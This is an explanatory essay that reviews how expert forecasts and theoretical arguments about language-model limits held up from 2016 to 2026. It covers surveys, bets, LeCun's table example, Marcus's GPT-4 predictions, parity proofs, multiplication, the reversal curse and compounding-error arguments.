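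Alexander suggests that people were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the date. If so, an answer of "seven years" would look prescient in 2023 if given in 2016 but not if given in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had repeated their earlier number of years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), likewise found that the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016 had moved later. A separate survey in late 2019, described in Horowitz's *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had found several near-term forecasts moving earlier, so forecasts did not consistently move later.

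The respondents knew much more about neural networks than the public did, but most worked on specialised problems, and the 2016 survey took only about 12 minutes. Their answers were mostly quick judgements, so they are weak evidence about careful forecasts based on how models work. They are better evidence that working in the field did not by itself give people an accurate sense of its pace. According to Planned Obsolescence, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the leap ChatGPT represented had surprised him and many others. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. If so, the field as a whole may have underestimated language models by more than the respondents did.

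### ChatGPT's effect on expectations, and the effect of wording

The third survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 responses from researchers who had published in six leading venues, a response rate of 15%. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2047. The estimate in the 2022 survey, little more than a year earlier, was 2060, which differed by only one year from the 2016 estimate.

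The wording of the question affected the answers more than the release of ChatGPT did. A different set of respondents, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, answered 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Even on the first question, people asked for a year gave a median of 17 years, while the answers of those asked for the chance by a given year implied 34. The forecast doubles when the question is reversed, so it is a poor guide to what respondents believe. AI Impacts averages the two versions, which hides the disagreement.

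The wording of the question also affected forecasts for individual tasks. In 2016, people who were asked for a year thought there was an even chance that AI could produce a top-40 pop song within 10 years. Others, who were asked for the probability of this happening within 10 years, put it at 27.5%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the report on the 2023 survey, lists the tasks that respondents expected AI to need more than ten years to achieve. The estimates were 19 years for writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 17 for wiring a house, and 27 for solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics.

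### LeCun's table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the inventors of modern neural networks, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought text could not teach. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as an imaginary "GPT-5000".

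This is a mechanism-based prediction and an impossibility claim, so one correct answer from a model trained on text would refute it. The version of GPT-3.5 behind the first ChatGPT answered correctly before the end of the year, which proved the prediction wrong. Current models also explain when friction will carry the object along and when the object will slip or topple.

LeCun's argument works only if nobody writes down such obvious facts and a model can learn only facts that somebody has written down. The first premise is doubtful, because physics textbooks discuss objects on moving surfaces and novels describe things falling off tables. The second had already looked weak when GPT-3 added numbers whose sums did not appear in its training data. LeCun may still be right that text is an inefficient way to learn about the physical world. Answering a question about a table does not require the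 control that a robot needs to push one, and one of the surveyed researchers' worst overestimates was for a robotics task. But his example could be tested in words, and his expertise led him to the wrong answer about it.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, who had warned about the Winograd test in 2011, wrote in *The Economist* in June 2022 about questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. They also asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

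GPT-3 did give these answers, but they did not prove that it was unable to tell sense from nonsense. A question normally implies that it has an answer, so a model that continues text plausibly will tend to supply one. A few days later, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a blog post, described a simple retest. The blogger told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer other questions normally. GPT-3 then rejected Hofstadter's questions and answered ordinary ones. His examples therefore showed GPT-3's default behavior, which matters to anyone relying on it, but they were poor evidence about what it could do.

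Hofstadter had expected hundreds of years to pass before anything even remotely like a human mind existed. In a 2023 interview quoted by Planned Obsolescence, he said that progress had "completely caught me off guard" and described a "certain kind of terror" at it. He mentioned translating, answering difficult questions and writing poetry as things computers "shouldn't be able to do". He had studied thinking for decades, but his theory of the mind had not led him to expect this progress, and he changed his forecast because of what the models did.

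### A sentence about stubborn John

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times*. They wrote that models "may well predict, incorrectly", that the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" means John will not talk to other people. The sentence actually means that other people cannot usefully talk to John.

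They argued that people understand sentences correctly because they know rules of grammar that no amount of data could teach, and that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". For example, "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means that John ate something. If "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" is shortened to "John is too stubborn to talk to", a program that works by analogy might conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to someone, when in the shortened sentence John is the person being talked to.

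The article did not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT. Readers who tried it got the correct meaning, and current models also explain the grammar. The forecast about this sentence turned out wrong, although its "may well" was too cautious for one correct answer to refute. The firmer claim about explaining syntax also turned out wrong. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked models to analyse the structure of newly written sentences and to find the sound rules of languages they had invented for the test. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, did far better than earlier models and often produced the kind of analysis that a linguistics student would.

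Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that a correct analysis does not explain why human languages have the rules they do. That claim is about linguistics as a science, so a model's answers about John cannot settle it.

### Caplan's exam

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT on his labour economics midterm and gave it a D. The exam asks students to judge whether a statement is true and explain why, so a memorised definition earns few marks. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, then bet Caplan that by January 2029 an AI could get an A on at least five out of six of his exams.

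Caplan based his bet on ChatGPT's weak performance on the midterm, not on a theory of language models. The product had been much praised, and he doubted that six years would be enough to fix it. About two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," Caplan wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." One exam did not meet the terms of the bet, but it was enough to overturn his forecast that such an improvement would take at least six years. His grade for ChatGPT was probably fair, but he was wrong to treat it as a guide to the next model.

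### Ricón's four bets

In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, José Luis Ricón published a carefully worded sceptical forecast on his blog, Nintil. He complained that it was easy to theorise about what AI would do by some unspecified date, and offered to bet up to $5,000 at even odds on each of four claims about 2026. He put his chance of losing at under 5%.

| By 2026, AI will not | Main conditions | Result |
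|---|---|---|
| Produce a Hollywood-level film from a prompt | At least an hour long, widely released and well reviewed, with only light editing | Right at the start of 2026 |
| Write a complex program from start to finish | More than 10,000 lines from a specification of 10 to 20 pages, at most 30% of it copied | Wrong |
| Write a significant share of the interesting posts and news that his readers read | At least 30% of the text, from a prompt without the main points | Not resolvable |
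| Design most of a serious engineering project, such as a car, a chip or a simple flashlight | Files that go into production without human corrections | Apparently right |

Ricón cancelled the software bet on 9 March 2025. He wrote that AI could already do the task, or would soon be able to, given a long enough prompt, and he named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If the 5% applied to this claim alone, his Brier score for it was about 0.90 and his log score was −3.0, both very poor.

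Ricón had tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. One prompt produced a mostly working *Tetris* of about 450 lines, but about six attempts at the card game *Set*, which had far fewer examples online, produced nothing playable. He concluded that Codex was not as good as a junior engineer, and that the hard parts of the job were debugging unexpected errors and working out what to do when the method was unclear. His description of Codex was accurate, but developers would next train models to do those hard parts, and the terms of his bet allowed a model to run its code, read the error messages and try again.

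Ricón also argued more generally that models lacked "true understanding", and he proposed a test for it. Someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length, so a model's accuracy should stay at 100% as the numbers get longer. GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply. Ricón acknowledged that people also make more mistakes on longer sums and use a calculator instead. He thought a model should do the equivalent by running a short program, which current models do. Within days he added an update, because researchers had made GPT-3 much better at long additions by spelling out the procedure in its prompt. He called this a substantial step in the right direction, though GPT-3 still failed on larger numbers.

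For films, he calculated that two hours at 24 frames a second is about 172,000 frames. For a 90% chance that all of them are right, each frame must have a more than 99.9999% chance of being right. LeCun's argument about compounding errors in text has the same form. The calculation assumes that every error matters and that errors are independent, though Ricón doubted that they are. The forecast held, but a film also needs a good story and a distributor, so the forecast's success is little evidence for or against the calculation.

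Ricón also predicted, correctly, that image models would reliably produce well-ordered text by 2026. He based this optimistic forecast on Google's Imagen, which could already do so some of the time. Here he extended a result he had seen, whereas on software he inferred a lasting limit from a failure. He openly questioned his own reasoning, asking, "Is it all vibes and I'm just justifying them with arguments?" He thought he could have written an equally convincing essay for the opposite conclusions.

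### Marcus on GPT-4

Before GPT-4 came out, some people expected little from it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *gpt-4 prediction*, forecast that businesses would use it for serious work of "roughly the same kind, in roughly the same amounts" as GPT-3, mostly marketing copy with some help in coding. The forecast was wrong about the amount, since use grew enormously. It was closer about the kind, because GPT-4 could not write good, publishable novels or do all the work of a junior programmer, which were the blogger's examples of a real change.

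Gary Marcus published a longer list of predictions, *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, on Christmas Day 2022. He first guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and that GPT-4 would eclipse ChatGPT, and he was right about both. He then made seven "dark predictions".

| Prediction | GPT-4 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will make stupid errors that are hard to predict | Right | Still true, though the errors are rarer |
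| 2. It will solve many old test items but reason unreliably, especially in longer scenarios | Right | Wrong for much of mathematics and programming |
| 3. Fluent false statements will be common and easy to induce, and others will copy much of the model | Right | False statements persist, though less often |
| 4. Its output will not connect reliably to other software | Right at first | Wrong |
| 5. It will not be a general intelligence, beat Meta's Cicero at *Diplomacy* unaided, or reliably drive a car or guide a versatile robot | Right, though largely untested | Not scored |
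| 6. Making it reliably follow human values will remain unsolved | Right | Still unsolved |
| 7. Scaling will be only part of the answer, and the field will return to more structured systems | Too early to judge | Partly borne out |

Marcus therefore had a very good record on GPT-4. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he writes that his predictions also largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending.

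The list is less impressive as a set of forecasts than this record suggests. In predictions 1, 3 and 6, Marcus forecast that a known problem would continue but gave no rate, so a handful of embarrassing examples is enough to confirm them. Prediction 3 would hold almost as well if models made a tenth as many false statements as before. These claims were worth making, because some enthusiasts in 2022 expected the problems to disappear, and persistent false statements are a serious obstacle to using models in medicine or law. But the predictions match the no-change baseline, and Marcus offered no way to tell slow improvement from none.

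The fourth prediction was more informative because developers could test it. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that a 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complex formatting instructions for other software less than 40% of the time. A new model scored 100% when OpenAI also blocked any token that would break the required format. Marcus was right about the model he was discussing, and ordinary engineering solved the formatting problem within two years. It did not make the content of the output correct, which also concerned him.

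He expected these errors because GPT-4 was rumoured to have essentially the same design as GPT-3. He inferred that it could not build internal models of how the world works, and would therefore fail to understand things "at an abstract level". The errors he predicted did occur, but later models, built on the same basic design with different training, became much better at the mathematical reasoning he described as unreliable. If the design had caused the errors, that improvement should have required a new design.

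The seventh prediction will take the longest to settle. Marcus expected general AI to come from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning, and he expected the field to shift away from pure scaling within a decade. Developers have since gone beyond scaling alone by adding search, code and reinforcement learning, but they have mostly not added knowledge by hand. He was therefore more accurate in predicting that other techniques would be needed than in predicting which ones.

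In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, Marcus reissued his earlier essay with the model's name changed and a few lines trimmed, remarking that he had been "right on the money" the first time. This was partly a joke about how little had changed, but it also shows the weakness of his list of predictions. They apply equally to both models, so they cannot measure the difference between them.

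### Marcus on 2024

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven shorter predictions for the year. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Prediction | What happened in 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | About 20, from more than ten companies, judging by computing power used in training | Right direction, number too low |
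| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | No GPT-5, but the first reasoning models | Right about GPT-5, wrong about the advance |
| Price wars | Companies cut prices repeatedly | Right |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | Rivals caught up quickly, but the leaders stayed much the same | Partly right |
| No robust solution to false statements | Nobody found one | Right |
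| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Use grew fast from a low base | Too early to judge "lasting", doubtful on "modest" |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Most model developers lost money, while the chip maker Nvidia earned very large profits | Right about most developers, wrong about the split |

Marcus's second prediction deserves the most credit and the most criticism. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025, so he was going against informed opinion when he correctly predicted that it would not. But he used GPT-5 as a stand-in for any massive advance, and the year's main advance came from reasoning models, which greatly raised scores in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI announced o3 in December but had not released it, so people disagreed at the time over whether it should count. Even without o3, the first reasoning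 model, o1, was available before the end of the year.

Marcus defends his profits prediction by excluding hardware companies, but his original seven-word prediction did not make that exception. He and his critics also meant different things by corporate adoption. They pointed to the number of companies trying AI, and he replied that a trial is not adoption. Neither side could show in December 2024 which trials would last.

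Reviewing his other predictions, Marcus admits to having been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation above $150 billion. He also says that his forecast of a year of disillusionment was overstated and that AI-written misinformation had done less harm than he feared. But he had warned in December 2022 that chatbots would be linked to deaths, and one was linked to a death in 2023. He had also predicted that language models would not quickly transform voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa, and through 2024 they did not. Marcus was generally more accurate about products and their reliability than about money or the next technical advance.

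### Whether the models had seen the questions

When later models correctly answered the questions critics had used as examples, the critics' main reply was that the models may have seen the published questions in training. Marcus's second prediction about GPT-4 includes this argument. LeCun had given his example of an object on a table on a popular podcast, Hofstadter's questions had appeared in a magazine, and Caplan had posted his exam and model answers on his blog.

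Caplan's case allows the clearest check of whether GPT-4 had already seen the answers. After readers suggested that it had, he gave it a new midterm that had never been online, and it got another A. His blog post probably doesn't explain the first A either, because most of GPT-4's training data came from before September 2021, more than a year before he published the post.

In a larger test in 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics word problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a public set, and gave both sets to many models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce the public problems tended to drop further. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about as well on both.

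The critics were therefore right to suspect that some models' scores came partly from memory. Predictions such as LeCun's were still wrong, because a model that had only memorized the answer about the table would fail when the object became a cup on a tray or a parcel on a moving lorry, and current models answer such variants too. However, the Scale AI test does not address Marcus's prediction that GPT-4 would be tripped up by "longer and more complex scenarios", because its new problems were short school exercises.

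## 2020 to 2026: limits derived from how transformers work

Critics such as LeCun argued from a broad description of language models, for example that they learn only from text. Other researchers started from the details of a model's design or training and worked out what limits should follow, sometimes with a mathematical proof. They stated their assumptions, so when a predicted limit turns out to be wrong, readers can usually find out which assumption was false.

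### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a further calculation combines the results.

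A transformer runs its layers one after another, but each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer question therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. GPT-3 runs 96 layers to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If a problem needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last, a model that has to answer immediately may not have enough layers to solve it.

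### Proofs about parity

The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The string 11000 has two 1s, so its parity is even. Changing any digit changes the parity, so a program must read every digit to be reliable.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers have trouble computing parity on long strings. He began with a simplified transformer in which each attention unit looks at only one position. For any such model, a small share of the digits can be set to capture nearly all of its attention. The model's answer then depends on a limited number of digits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored digits changes the correct answer but not the model's, so the model must get one of the two strings wrong.

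Hahn proved a weaker result for real transformers, which blend information from many positions. Changing one digit in a string of n digits changes the model's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As strings get longer, the outputs for strings with an even and an odd number of 1s become almost identical, and the model can do little better than chance at telling them apart. He proved similar limits for checking whether brackets match.

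Hahn noted that for any maximum length, it is possible to build a transformer that handles every string up to that length. He did not predict that real models would fail at any particular length, and he wrote that his results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations" of real systems.

Hahn's second proof relies on small differences staying small, but layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside the model, can enlarge them. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) designed a transformer by hand that recognises parity perfectly, using layer normalisation to keep the model's confidence high. Their design does not show that training would find the same solution.

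Merrill and Sabharwal describe a more general limit in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), building on their earlier proofs. A transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers if its parts can take majority votes. The class includes parity, because a circuit can use such votes to count. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computation is true, the class excludes the problem of finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

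### How writing out steps changes the premise

These limits apply to a model that answers immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought runs its whole stack of layers again for each token, and each run can use what the model has already written. To find the parity of 11000, it can read the digits from left to right and write down the parity so far:

| Digit | Parity so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | odd |
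| 1 | even |
| 0 | even |
| 0 | even |
| 0 | even |

The model needs only the previous row and the next digit to fill in each row, and this calculation is no harder for the thousandth digit than for the second. The number of sequential steps now grows with the length of the string, so the premise that it is fixed no longer holds.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different numbers of steps.

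| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still not the one-way street problem |
| In proportion to n | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including parity |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows in this way |

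The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with no limit on its number of steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. This result applies to a slightly idealised transformer with the right weights. It does not show that training will find those weights, or that anyone could afford to run the model for long enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal published their results in October 2023, about a year before the first reasoning models. The results gave good reason to expect that longer chains of thought would let models solve new kinds of problem. This was a success for theory, although experiments in 2022 had already shown that writing out steps greatly improved models' arithmetic.

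Models can still fail on very short strings. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to answer with only an integer, and it got the parity of 11000 wrong. Hahn's theorem concerns long strings and allows a transformer to handle all strings of five digits, so this error doesn't confirm it. GPT-5.2 had not learned a reliable method. It also judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never balance. The version that reasons before answering often made similar mistakes with brackets, so written steps make a correct solution possible but don't guarantee it.

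Some people drew much stronger conclusions from the theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) described proofs by Binghui Peng and colleagues that transformers cannot solve certain problems that combine many facts or steps. Peng said that a larger model can solve harder problems, but the problems can always be made larger too. The same is true of any computer with fixed memory and time, so this limit is little help in predicting which useful tasks models will fail. The article also said that ways of pushing transformers past their limits, including chain of thought, "increasingly look like short-term fixes". That was a poor forecast, since reasoning models had appeared a few months earlier and much of the progress since then has come from them.

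### Multiplying large numbers

Long multiplication is a good test of step-by-step calculation because an error in an early product or carry makes the final answer wrong. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Faith and Fate* to test two hypotheses. They suspected that transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of calculations from their training data, and would therefore fail on problems of unfamiliar sizes. They also expected errors to accumulate, so accuracy would fall quickly as the numbers got longer.

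The first results supported them. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. For two four-digit numbers, Quanta Magazine reports, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%. To rule out a lack of training as the cause, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved almost all new problems of the sizes in that training set, but only 2% of those that multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a size the set did not include.

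Dziri and colleagues also correctly predicted which parts of a wrong answer were likely to be right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it without doing the whole calculation. The models had learned this shortcut and several others.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on problems with every step written out. It again did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even after extra training that cost $40,000. They concluded that working through a problem one token at a time "presents a fundamental challenge" that step-by-step instructions could not resolve.

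Later models show that this conclusion was too strong. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for ten multiplication problems with five-digit numbers, each attempted three times. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, uses seven problems with numbers up to nine digits long.

| Model | Year of test | Numbers multiplied | Correct |
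|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Two 3-digit numbers | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Two 4-digit numbers | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | Two 5-digit numbers | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Two 5-digit numbers | 4 of 30 |
| o1 | 2025 | Two 5-digit numbers | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 | 2026 | From 2 to 9 digits each | 35 of 35 each |

Progress was uneven. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, did much worse than V3. The University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* reported in November 2024 that even o1 was unreliable with large numbers. The nine-digit result also calls for some caution, because models may well have seen the problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, before. As of May 2025 the test had recorded no correct answers to it, but the test was then using a rounded answer and could have marked a correct one wrong.

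Comparing the same model with more and less reasoning gives clearer evidence. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 20.6% to 42.2%. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models working without written steps now get more than 90% of three-digit products right, but even the leading ones still can't compute five-digit products.

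Dziri and colleagues were right that multiplication without written steps quickly becomes too hard for language models, but wrong that writing out the steps could not solve the problem. They had trained GPT-3 to imitate one written procedure, whereas developers reward reasoning models for reaching correct answers, which encourages the models to check their work. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked the computing power to test the limits further, but the training they had tried did not justify the word "fundamental".

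Some evidence also suggests that larger models depend less on memory. Sato compared the accuracy of seven Qwen2.5 models on multiplication with how often the numbers appear in web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. The 32-billion-parameter model's first mistake was to give 34 × 29 as 1006 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the error is 20, which looks more like a carrying mistake than a failure of memory.

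### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but a language model often can't. The researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, each in one order. When the description came before the name in both the training text and the question, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training text put the name first and the question gave the description, GPT-3 almost never gave the right name, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and rewording the facts did not help.

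GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid some questions about private individuals.

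A simple explanation for the failure is that training a model to predict B after A does not directly teach it to predict A after B. But Berglund and colleagues called the failure "surprising" and discovered it by experiment rather than deriving it in advance.

The explanation led to successful remedies. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, an ordinary next-word predictor, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

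The reversal curse affects what a model can recall from its training. If the prompt states that "A is B", the model can easily infer that "B is A", so a model that looks up Mary Lee Pfeiffer can answer the question about her son. More training text is a less reliable fix, because many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may not state them in both orders, as Golovneva and colleagues point out.

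### Counting letters

A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so the word "strawberry" may reach it as two or three pieces. In 2024, many people shared examples of model outputs that gave "strawberry" two r's instead of three. A common explanation was that a model can't count letters that aren't in its input. But tokenisation alone doesn't make the failure inevitable, because a model can learn how its tokens are spelled from text that spells words out.

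*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 scored 99.8% and GPT-4 99.9%. But GPT-4 still made counting mistakes. It correctly counted 30 letters in one list, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The researchers noted that 30 appears in text much more often than 29.

GPT-4 also had trouble picking out particular letters. When asked to combine the first letters of several words, it was right 76% of the time, but only 3% of the time with the second letters. The reasoning model o1 later scored 100% and 99.9% on these tasks, although it also works with tokens. Current models also count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. Tokenisation makes such tasks harder, but the claim that it makes them impossible was wrong.

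### Failures predicted from the training objective

The most successful predictions in this area come from *Embers of Autoregression*. McCoy and colleagues worked out where learning to predict the next word in internet text should cause models to make errors, even on tasks with a single correct answer.

Their main argument uses Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

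P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is the probability of the output text, regardless of the question. If a model had mastered a task completely, it would give every wrong answer a probability of zero, and the last term would not matter. If it gives several answers some probability, the last term favors the more common text. The researchers therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally simple, and that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output.

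One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" A shift of 1 is a common textbook example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers. Other shifts are rarer but no more complicated. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding them was very uneven:

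| Shift | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | At least 50% |
| Any other | Under 3% |

A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2, but GPT-4 tended to produce fluent sentences that were wrong. It decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. With a shift of 13, it got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words.

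The theory also correctly predicted where GPT-4 would do about as well on a task as on its reverse. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. If it had simply been bad at working backwards, it should have done much worse on descending numbers too.

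One detail did not fit the theory, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers examined. The researchers also published their predictions together with the results and chose tasks that they expected to be difficult. Even so, few people would have thought to compare shifts of 2 and 3 without the theory.

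McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would find some tasks harder than others, not that they would be unable to do them. This claim held up when they tested o1 a year later in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On a cipher test, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more tokens before giving improbable answers. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, but some differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the letter "i".

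*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic. Several open reasoning models had 32 attempts at each problem. They solved every addition problem in ordinary base 10 and did worst on multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. One small DeepSeek model failed to solve 6% of three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74% of four-digit ones. Base 7 follows the same rules as base 10, but people rarely use it. However, models may convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which would add steps and chances to make mistakes.

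The predictions from *Embers of Autoregression* lasted because they did not depend on how good models were overall. However, they included no dates or scores. In 2023, someone could have used them to predict that a shift of 2 would be harder for GPT-4's successor than a shift of 3, but not whether the model would get both right.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

LeCun made a much broader prediction from the way models produce text. Like Ricón's calculation about the frames of a film, it assumes that small errors add up until failure is almost certain. His slides, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, start with a probability e that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

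P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance of being correct. Halving the error rate only about doubles the length of answer the model can give with the same reliability. LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate, but argued that it could not remove the problem and that models of this kind were "doomed".

If e were 1%, the formula would give an answer of 2,000 tokens about a two in a billion chance of being correct. Yet reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and solve difficult mathematics problems, so either fatal errors are much rarer or the formula's assumptions are wrong.

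One doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Most tokens are easy to predict, and errors tend to cluster in problems that are hard for the model. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and has a 2% error rate per token on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets about 57% of 100-token answers right, compared with 37% if every token had an independent 1% chance of error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

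The more important assumption is that a model can't repair its errors. Dziri and colleagues gave a version of the argument that allows for repair. Suppose that a correct calculation goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an incorrect one returns to the right track with probability c. If sₙ is the probability of being on the right track after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

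As n grows, sₙ approaches c/(c + e) instead of zero. The table shows the effect when the error rate is 1% and the calculation starts out correct.

| Chance of repair at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c would be much smaller than e because they had in mind wrong intermediate results that lead to the right answer by luck. Reasoning models can do better than luck by recalculating a result or trying another method. Some systems also run code or use a separate checker to find errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but argues that it describes the wrong system if a model that includes error repair fits the data better.

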